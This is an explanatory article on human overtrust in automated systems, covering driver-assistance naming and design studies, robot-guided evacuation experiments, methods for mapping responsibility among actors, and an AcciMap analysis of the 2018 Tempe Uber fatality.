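# Mapping who is responsible when people overtrust automated systems

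## What overtrust and responsibility mean

Overtrust means expecting an automated system to perform better, or more safely, than it can. A driver who expects a car to brake for every obstacle overtrusts it if the car's sensors miss some of them. Researchers began studying the problem in the 1990s, mostly in autopilots and factory automation, and roboticists began much later. Most of this research concerns the user's psychology. But users rarely form their expectations alone. A manufacturer names and advertises the product, an employer may decide who has to use it, and a regulator decides whether it may go on sale. If someone is harmed, any of these parties may be partly responsible, and "responsibility" has several meanings that people easily confuse.

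### Trust, reliance and how they fail

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust in this sense differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

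Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities", and distrust is the opposite error. Trust can also be too coarse to reflect how a system's capabilities change with conditions. A driver who trusts lane-keeping equally on a dry motorway and on a snowy lane may be about right on average and still overtrust it in the snow. Both overtrust and distrust can do harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they could have brought.

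Overreliance is the behaviour that follows from overtrust, when a person leaves to the system what they should still do or check themselves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that definitions from different disciplines agree that overreliance is typically unintentional. This matters for blame because a person who overrelies has usually not decided to shirk.

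Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. Complacency is reduced watchfulness over a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, links complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examines the first failure after a run of correct performance. It treats wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead counts people's mistakes in both cases as automation bias, and cites evidence of it among people who use AI in medical diagnosis.

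One driver can show all of these, as in this invented example. She expects her car to brake for stationary lorries, which it cannot reliably do (overtrust). Over several weeks of uneventful commuting, she looks at the road less and less (complacency). One morning she answers a message while the car steers (overreliance), notices brake lights ahead, and keeps typing because no warning has sounded (automation bias).

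Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these terms this clearly. *Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of an online workshop, describes automation bias as thinking that technology is more capable than it is, which makes it hard to tell from overtrust. It does separate overtrust, in which a person actively assumes a capability, from complacency, in which the person has only stopped watching.

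### Misjudging the risk

A gap between expectation and capability gives little indication of the stakes. Aroyo and colleagues also quote the roboticist Alan Wagner and his co-authors, who describe overtrusting a robot as misunderstanding a risk. The person underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss that would follow, or both.

Suppose, for example, that a driving system fails dangerously on 1 trip in 1,000 and each failure does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 units per trip. A driver who believes the system fails on 1 trip in 100,000 would estimate it at 0.001 units, a hundred times too low. Now suppose that watching the road would prevent all of this harm and takes effort equivalent to 0.02 units of harm per trip. Watching is worthwhile, because it prevents five times as much harm as the effort it takes. The driver weighs the two correctly but uses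 the wrong failure rate, so the effort seems twenty times as large as the harm it would prevent, and they look away.

A second driver might know the true failure rate but imagine that a failure means a scraped bumper, worth 1 unit. This driver also arrives at 0.001 and looks away. Publishing failure statistics would correct only the driver who has the wrong rate.

A driver has about a 90% chance of completing 100 trips without a failure at the true rate and a 99.9% chance at the believed rate, so the driver can learn almost nothing from 100 good trips about which rate is right. A manufacturer with data from 100,000 cars, each making one trip a day, would see about 100 failures on the first day, compared with about one expected at the believed rate.

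### The evacuation experiment

An early demonstration with a physical robot came from the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, reports a main experiment with 26 participants and several smaller exploratory ones. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), from the university's research institute, GTRI, describes the set-up. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the study. Each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which in some runs first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

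The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now with red lights on, pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs over it. All 26 followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes before.

*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (R&D World, 2016) reports Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers. Of these, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 16 people in the exploratory runs, 11 of whom followed the robot. For several volunteers, the robot had stopped on the way to the room, and an experimenter had told them it had broken down. According to GTRI, participants questioned the robot only when it made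 obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Participants relied on the robot when they followed it, but overtrust is only one possible explanation. The researchers surmised that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also suggested participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. An experiment by Salem and co-authors, which Aroyo and colleagues describe, gives another reason to doubt that following a robot shows trust in it. A robot's erratic behaviour lowered people's opinion of its reliability and trustworthiness, yet they carried out most of its odd requests, including some that damaged property or leaked information.

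The result also did not fit the same group's earlier findings. Robinette, Howard and Wagner report in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* that even one mistake could cause a large loss of trust in their past experiments. Later work has not settled the matter. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual evacuation with remote participants. When the robot led people all the way to the exit, 75% followed it. The share fell to 60% if the robot had made an earlier mistake, to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to under 12% with both. When robots stood at fixed points and directed people from one to the next, 27% followed the directions with no mistake and no crowd, and 2 to 3% did so against a crowd.

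With physical robots, compliance has again been high. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants. They tested 112 people under various conditions and found that 95.28% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. Going to a less familiar exit is not necessarily a mistake, so that figure measures compliance more than overtrust. Wagner says that his laboratory's attempts to confirm simulation findings in physical experiments gave mixed results, and that it is hard to make a fake emergency convincing without putting anyone at risk. The 2016 experiment is therefore good evidence that people can follow a machine they have just seen fail, but not of how often they would do so in a real fire.

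### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose that a real fire had injured someone who followed such a robot. "Who was responsible?" could then mean four different things.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. For example, a building manager must keep the exits clear whether or not a fire ever starts. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, with or without blame, and whoever switched the robot on has some of it. Legal responsibility means being liable to pay, obey an order or be punished, and it varies from country to country. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome. A person ordinarily deserves blame only if they could have known better and could have acted differently.

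One actor can have some of these kinds of responsibility without the others. Suppose a van owner installs an update to her van's braking software exactly as the manufacturer instructs. The update contains a fault that no owner could detect, and the van hits a parked car. She fulfilled her role responsibility, which was to maintain the van. She has causal responsibility because installing the update contributed to the crash, but she has no moral responsibility for it. If her country makes owners pay for damage regardless of fault, she still has legal responsibility.

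Accountability differs from all four because it always involves a second party. An accountable party must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A manufacturer that posts a crash analysis on its website is being open, but it becomes accountable when a regulator can demand the analysis, question it and order a recall.

Discussions of who must do what in driving often start from SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. Aroyo and colleagues note that a driver's liability will depend partly on the level of automation.

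| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and intervene at any time |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when the system issues a request |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and can reach a safe stop unaided | Nothing while those conditions hold |
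| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

Level 2, or partial driving automation, leaves the person with a full duty to supervise but very little to do. The levels describe how the work is divided between person and system, not who pays after a crash or whether the person is able to do their share. Aroyo and colleagues cite Belgium's Highway Code, which requires drivers to always be able to perform the necessary driving actions. They doubt that a driver who has been relying on automation can respond adequately to an emergency within a second or two.

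### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The van owner was easy to assess because she was the only person considered. Imagine instead that a car with partial driving automation runs into a stopped lorry. An engineer had allowed ten seconds of inattention before an alert. A marketing team had picked a product name that suggested a self-driving car, and a fleet manager had set a schedule that rewarded long shifts. The approval authority had tested the alert only in daylight. The driver looked away. Perhaps no single contribution would have caused the crash on its own, and none of these people knew everything the others had done. Ethicists use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases like this, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible, and each can point to somebody else.

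A responsibility gap is a harm for which no party can fairly be held responsible, or a safety task that no party has been assigned. People usually notice the unassigned task last. In the lorry case, nobody may have had the job of checking what drivers thought the product's name meant. A harm with many contributors does not always leave a gap. With good records, an investigator might find that the engineer, the marketing team and the fleet manager all deserve some blame. A gap in moral responsibility remains only if the contributors lacked the knowledge or control that fair blame requires.

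It is debatable how common such gaps are. Whoever chose to release a system whose effects nobody could predict arguably deserves blame for that choice. This argument is strong against a manufacturer that skipped its tests, but weaker in the lorry case, where the danger came from a combination of name, schedule and alert that no single party had chosen. Lawmakers can close the legal side of a gap by making someone pay regardless of fault, but that does not settle who is morally responsible. Blaming the person closest to the harm does not settle it either, and may make that person a liability sink, who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and could not properly check.

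The lorry case also suggests that the user's state of mind is too narrow a focus. One can describe the driver's false belief exactly without knowing where it came from or who could have corrected it. Lee and See listed organisational structure, culture, reputation and gossip among the influences on trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* adds interfaces without friction, language models that cannot reliably express uncertainty, and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative. All of these can give users the impression that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias also appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Users control few of these factors. Training might correct one driver's belief about the brakes, but the next driver would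 face the same product name, schedule and ten-second alert. Aroyo and colleagues therefore called for an analysis of the whole ecosystem in which overtrust occurs, where the user is one actor among several.

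## Listing the actors, institutions and design choices

The call for this analysis came out of a half-day workshop at a robotics conference on 4 September 2020. According to Aroyo and colleagues, 25 people took part, from fields including law, philosophy, anthropology and robotics engineering. In the last session, participants named the issues they thought most important. The moderators grouped the answers into the research agenda, which some participants wrote up over the following months. One of its six topics is the socio-technical ecosystem, meaning the people, organisations, rules and technical parts that together determine how a system is built, understood and used.

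Aroyo and colleagues asked researchers to map the actors, components and functions around a robot and how they relate to one another. An actor is a person, an organisation or an automated system that does something in the ecosystem. The map should cover everything from one person using one machine to policy, law and the economy. It would help people assess the robot's risks and, "at least in theory", attribute responsibility if something went wrong. Aroyo and colleagues also suggested that attitudes to institutions carry over to machines, so that someone who doubts a country's healthcare system may doubt its healthcare robots too. Faith in a hospital could presumably carry over in the same way, even if the robot's designers did nothing to encourage it.

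They did not map any particular system, propose a method or say where a map should end. The organisers had recruited through Twitter and their own networks, so the agenda reflects what a small, self-selected group found pressing. A 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, came closer to naming the parties. In *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues want universities to teach engineers about misuse, businesses to assess risks and explain their products' limits, and governments to write and enforce the rules. These duties would apply to any robot, but a map is useful in a particular case only if it names the firm, office or person responsible.

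### From the system's life to a list of actors

Mapping responsibility starts with specifying the system and its use. "Driver assistance" is too broad, because products at the same level of automation can behave differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, described three Level 2 systems in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). When the driver turned the wheel, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept lane centring on, Tesla's Autopilot switched it off, and Cadillac's Super Cruise suspended it until the driver stopped steering. A driver who changes cars may therefore expect the wrong response.

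Who uses the system, and for what, also matters, because a private owner, a delivery driver and a weekend renter may have identical software but learn about it from different people. Some drivers may not know which features their car has, and *Do I have it?*, a study of driver assistance, examines how they find out. A description narrow enough to map might be "lane centring with adaptive cruise control, current software, on motorways, with paid delivery drivers". Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead.

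The mapper then lists who acts at each stage of the system's life. For lane centring, the list might begin with the people who label road images to train the software and the firm that makes the camera. It continues with those who design, test and approve the system, then the advertising agency, the dealer and anyone who trains drivers to use it. It also includes the road authority, because the cameras need visible lane markings, and the workshop that replaces a windscreen, because it may have to realign the camera behind it. The police, insurers and investigators become involved after a crash, and the investigators' findings might not reach the designers.

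A list in order of time can miss actors with authority over several stages at once. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described socio-technical systems in layers, with government at the top and the hazardous work at the bottom. For an automated system the levels are government, regulators, the company, its management, its staff and the equipment. They face different pressures. Changes in the political climate bear on the top level, while the equipment at the bottom changes as fast as the technology does, so a regulator may find itself writing rules for a version that nobody sells any more. (Rasmussen's AcciMap, a diagram of how an accident came about, uses the same levels.)

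Placing each actor on a level makes an empty level easy to see. One company can appear several times, since its board, marketing manager and sales staff know different things. The scheme fits workplaces better than private life, though. A delivery driver has a fleet manager, but a private car owner has none, and the nearest substitute may be the dealer or the car's own alerts.

The mapper records what each actor believes the system can do, where that belief comes from, and what the actor can change. Beliefs matter at every level because regulators, like drivers, can overtrust a system. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four communities that must each decide whether to trust the same autonomous spacecraft: those who promote the technology, the engineers and testers, the mission's operators, and the people who want its results.

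Each entry needs a note of how the mapper knows it, because an interview is much better evidence of a belief than a job title. It also needs a date. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), from the market-research firm JD Power, reports that 58% of 2,898 American vehicle owners surveyed in April 2026 correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. Using the 2024 figure would now understate what owners know. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026), a project that runs to mid-2027 and could lead to a regular survey, may provide newer figures on driver assistance.

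### A sample table

The table below covers the delivery drivers' lane-centring system. Its entries are illustrative, and a real map would need evidence for each.

| Level | Actor | What it believes the system can do | Where the belief comes from | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Transport ministry | Reduce crashes | Industry briefings, crash statistics | Traffic law, the regulator's budget |
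| Regulator | Approval authority | Hold the lane in the official tests | The manufacturer's test file | Test conditions, recalls |
| Company | Manufacturer | Hold the lane on marked motorways, except in sharp bends and low sun | Its own tests, data from cars in use | Where the feature works, alerts, software |
| Company | Camera supplier | Detect painted lines with a stated accuracy | Bench tests | The camera and its specification |
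| Company | Insurer | Reduce claims | Claims records | Premiums, policy terms |
| Management | Manufacturer's marketing manager | Take the strain out of motorway driving | Product brief, a test drive in good weather | Name, advertisements |
| Management | Fleet manager | Keep a tired driver in lane | Brochure, dealer's presentation | Shifts, training, choice of vehicle |
| Staff | Dealer's salesperson | Steer by itself on most roads | A short product course | What customers hear at handover |
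| Staff | Delivery driver | Follow any motorway bend | Name, fleet manager, uneventful trips | Own attention, whether to switch it on |
| Staff | Windscreen fitter | Work as before with new glass | Experience with older cars | Camera alignment |
| Equipment | Lane-centring software | None (its code assumes that detected lines mark the lane) | Designers' assumptions | Steering, when alerts sound |
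| Outside the levels | Motorcyclist in the next lane | None (assumes that a person is steering) | Ordinary experience | Almost nothing |

Of the people in this table, the manufacturer's engineers know most about how the system handles sharp bends. The driver needs this knowledge most, but her belief comes from the product's name, her manager and her own trips, none of which gave her the test data. She can change only her own behaviour. The marketing manager and the fleet manager could each correct many drivers' beliefs at once, but they formed theirs from a brief, a brochure and demonstrations.

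### Design choices that raise expectations

A second list covers the design choices through which these actors influence what others expect. For each choice, it should record who made it, who could reverse it and how good the evidence of its effect is.

Some of the best evidence concerns product names. *What's in a name?* reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, without mentioning the makes of car. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other names. For every behaviour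 in the survey, the share of drivers who thought it was safe was highest for "Autopilot". The other four names differed less from one another.

The answers did not match what the systems could do. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, yet fewer respondents said doing so was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot. Tesla told Digital Trends that it disagreed with the conclusion and that the survey did not represent the perceptions of Tesla owners. The point about owners is fair, because few of the respondents had experience with such systems. The survey therefore measures what a name suggests to a newcomer, such as a buyer or someone borrowing a car, and not what an owner believes after a year. "Autopilot" was also already famous, so some respondents may have been remembering news stories.

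AAA, the American motoring association, reports that its research foundation gave 90 people a short introduction to the same car's driving system, using invented names to avoid the problem of fame. Half heard that it was called "AutonoDrive" and had an upbeat training session about its capabilities and convenience. The others heard "DriveAssist" and had a session that put more weight on its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group came away more confident, but because the groups differed in both name and training, nobody can tell how much the name contributed. The mapper should list both the name and the training, which different departments may control.

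The effect of advertising is harder to isolate because drivers see it alongside other information. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) mentions concern about the media as well as manufacturers' marketing, so journalists and reviewers belong on the map. In July 2026, The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* reported a survey of over 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Two-thirds believed that advertising overstated what these systems can do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse as the leading cause of safety problems. These are professional opinions about drivers, and a brake manufacturer paid for the survey. Some marketing has also led to legal action, from which a mapper can learn who approved the wording.

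Hands-free operation appears to matter more once people own the car. In a 2022 study, IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems. It asked whether they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, although none of the vehicles were.

| System | Hands-free design | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
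| Super Cruise | Yes | 53% |
| Autopilot | No | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | No | 12% |

IIHS thought that design and marketing had probably contributed to the differences, and pointed to Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. But the groups also differed in sex and age. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. People who want to do other things at the wheel may also choose a hands-free car. Neither Autopilot nor ProPILOT Assist was hands-free, so the gap between them must have some other cause, perhaps the name.

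Super Cruise owners expressed the most confidence in this survey, although the name had not stood out among newcomers in 2018. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a name shapes expectations before use and the design shapes them afterwards. If so, changing the name would do little to change existing owners' expectations. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* found that drivers appear to prefer features that require them to stay engaged, so a manufacturer cannot simply say that customers insist on hands-free driving.

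Alerts and displays can correct a driver's expectation of the system or leave it unchanged. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* reports that about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, although some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. Many ProPILOT Assist users had never received an attention reminder. A driver who never gets one might conclude that she is attentive enough, whether or not she is. Most users found reminders helpful, but some tried to get round the safeguards. Sellers of devices for doing so, if there are any, would also be actors.

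In another study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard and gave half of them a brief introduction to the icons. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the system to detect. The introduction helped people notice that lane centring had become inactive, though they often could not say why. A dealer who explains the icons may therefore solve only part of the problem, leaving the rest to the display's designers. Training also depends on drivers taking part. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) measured whether drivers would engage with training but did not test whether it worked, so a mapper who finds a training course should not yet count it as a safeguard.

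Missing limits are easy to overlook because nobody has to write them into a specification. If a driver can switch on lane centring in a village street, she may reasonably infer that it works there. The mapper should record who decided not to restrict it, or that nobody considered restricting it. There is public support for limits on driverless cars. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans polled would require manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their vehicles can operate safely and to keep them within those conditions. The group commissioned the poll and campaigns for such rules.

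Human-like features can increase or reduce overtrust. The social robot Pepper makes small random movements of its eyes and hands, which Aroyo and colleagues say create an impression of competence. People may trust a human-like robot too much because it seems kind or honest. They may also trust a machine-like robot too much because they think machines are unbiased and make no mistakes. In that case, a more human appearance might remind them that the robot can be wrong, so removing a face or a voice is not necessarily safer. The entry for a human-like feature should say "effect unknown" until someone has tested it with its intended users.

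### Trust between organisations

Organisations can also overtrust one another's claims. In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, Glomsrud and Bach (2023) studied a small electric passenger ferry for the Norwegian city of Trondheim. The ferry was not yet fully autonomous, but they imagined a version that was and sorted its stakeholders by how severely an accident would affect them.

| Group | Examples | What they need to trust | What they risk |
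|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand | Passengers, remote operators, swimmers, kayakers, other vessels | That the ferry is safe and secure | Injury, death, distress |
| Second-hand | Manufacturers, developers, suppliers | That parts work as claimed and people use the ferry as intended | Liability |
| Third-hand | Regulators, investors, insurers | That manufacturers comply and operators run the ferry as approved | Money, reputation |

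Each group depends on the others' work. A regulator assumes that the manufacturer has followed the rules, and the manufacturer assumes that the rules cover the dangers that matter. If both assumptions are wrong, passengers bear the risk. Glomsrud and Bach describe overtrust between organisations as assuming that everything is fine instead of checking. On the ferry itself, an operator could overtrust the technology and skip the boarding checklist.

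The ferry paper is a thought experiment with invented characters and two invented outcomes, and does not measure how often organisations overtrust each other. Both authors work for DNV, a company that provides assurance, which means systematically collecting and communicating evidence that justifies confidence. They conclude that assurance is the only proven way to maintain the right kind of trust, but the ferry example cannot establish this. Their grouping still usefully adds to Rasmussen's levels. He placed regulators near the top because of their authority, while the ferry paper puts them in the last group because an accident would not injure them. A map that records both authority and exposure to harm shows when the people who decide are not the ones who would get hurt. A useful map would also record whose claims each organisation accepts and which of those claims it checks.

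An automated system gets harder to check as more firms contribute to it. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, who study technology and law, describe algorithmic supply chains, in which several firms' data and software together produce a result, though no single firm may see the whole. Suppose a car stays in its lane only if four parts from four suppliers all work, and each part fails on 1 trip in 100, independently of the others. All four work on 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of trips, so the system fails on about 4 trips in 100. If each supplier truthfully reports a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the car maker takes that figure for the whole system, it will underestimate the failures by a factor of about four.

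The conditions behind a figure can also get lost as it passes from one firm to the next. A camera supplier may have measured its 1 in 100 figure on dry roads and said so on page 40 of a specification, but the next firm may have copied only the number. The mapper can look for such gaps by asking each firm who supplies it, whom it supplies, and what it assumes about each of them, then asking every firm named the same questions until no new firms come up. If a firm lists a customer that does not list it as a supplier, there may be an intermediary that nobody has mentioned.

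### Where to stop and who gets left out

These links lead to almost everyone if followed far enough. A practical rule is to include an actor if it influences what others believe about the system, can change how the system works or how people use it, or could be harmed by it. The firm that paints the motorway's lane markings therefore belongs on the map, while the firm that supplied steel for the car's doors probably does not. The boundary also depends on the map's purpose. A team redesigning one alert can leave out the transport ministry, but an inquiry into why the authority approved that alert must include it. The mapper should record who was excluded and why, so that others can object.

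Bystanders are easy to overlook because they neither buy nor operate the system. Glomsrud and Bach grouped swimmers and kayakers with passengers but wrote the rest of their case from the passengers' point of view, on the grounds that passengers face the greatest risk. Unlike bystanders, though, passengers can refuse to board. When using a table like the one above, the mapper can find missing bystanders by listing possible injuries and checking whether each victim has a row.

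Maps of responsibility tend to leave out contractors and name only the company that hires them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety say a US Senate hearing revealed that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has remote personnel in the Philippines as well as in the United States. Such staff give guidance to the vehicles, and 79% of those polled thought they should have to meet safety standards. A map that listed only "the operator" would leave out these staff, along with the questions of who trains them and what they can see. This kind of omission can be spotted by looking for tasks with nobody assigned to them, such as responding when a vehicle requests guidance.

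Tracing who would pay after an imagined crash will usually lead to insurers, which a description of how the system works may omit. They can change premiums and policy terms, and their claims records may reveal a problem before any single driver notices it.

The people who draw the map overlook things too. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged that their group mainly represented researchers, most of them from the Global North, and said that later versions of their roadmap would need other views. Engineers may list every sensor separately but put "the public" in a single row. Asking members of the public can add to the map. In a study that Glomsrud and Bach cite, potential ferry passengers worried about crime and vandalism on a boat without staff, which led to talk of onboard cameras and a way to contact a remote operator. The map would then need rows for whoever watches the cameras and for the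 authority that enforces privacy law.

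## Tracing how overtrust develops across the system

The mapper has to work out how the actors affected one another, because a list of actors and their beliefs does not explain how those beliefs arose or why nobody corrected them. Safety researchers have two well-known approaches to this. In AcciMap, the mapper draws lines between causes at different levels of a system. In STAMP, a model of accidents by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, the mapper examines who controls what and which information they act on. Both are easier to follow with a real accident, such as the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which is unusually well documented, from the car's software to the state's rules.

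### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, was on its second lap of an 11-mile route. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

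| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round her |
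| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the system starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Its designers also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests.

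Two separate decisions explain why the car did not brake hard. First, the designers of Uber's own system worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they made it delay braking for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator. After that second, the system would brake at its permitted maximum only if this could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

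The second decision was to switch off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

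The operator was therefore the main safeguard. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and that she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

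Uber had a camera pointing at the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put a second employee in the passenger seat to take notes. It removed that person after introducing a tablet that simplified note-taking, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

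Uber's test group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had done so, while 62 held test permits in California alone. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing with a person in the car.

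The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

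### AcciMap: causes at every level

An AcciMap is a diagram with Rasmussen's levels as its rows and the accident at the bottom. The analyst first writes down the outcome, then collects possible causes from reports, interviews and records. For each one, the analyst asks whether the accident would probably still have happened, and done as much harm, without it. If so, the analyst leaves it off the map. Each remaining factor goes on the level of whoever made the decision, which may be far from where the effect appeared. The analyst then draws a line from each factor to whatever it produced or allowed.

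The last check is to follow the lines in both directions. A factor with no line leading down from it has no known connection to the accident, so the analyst needs to find evidence of one or delete the factor. A factor near the bottom with no line leading into it, such as "The operator looked at her phone," usually means that the analyst stopped asking why too soon.

A shortened AcciMap of the Tempe crash might contain the entries below. The facts come from the NTSB's report, but some of the links are inferences.

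| Level | Factor | What it led to or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Arizona required no application for tests with a person on board | No outside review of how Uber would deal with inattentive operators |
| Regulator | NHTSA did not evaluate self-assessments | States had no federal judgement to rely on |
| Company | Uber had no safety plan or safety division | Managers removed safeguards without a full assessment of the combined risk |
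| Management | Uber removed the second employee | One person watched the road, with nobody to remind her of her task |
| Management | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings | Her phone use continued |
| Staff | The operator watched a programme | She looked up about one second before impact |
| Equipment | The software discarded earlier positions | It registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact |
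| Equipment | Neither braking system was free to brake hard | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The road would need an entry too. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath and ended near where Herzberg crossed, although there were signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

The map starts with the operator and moves up through the missing second employee and the unwatched recordings to a company without a safety plan and a state that never asked for one. The evidence is weaker for the higher links. Volvo's simulation is good evidence for the link between the disabled braking and the impact, but there is no comparable evidence that an application process in Arizona would have kept a second employee in the car. An analyst can draw the well-supported links as solid lines and the weaker ones as dotted lines.

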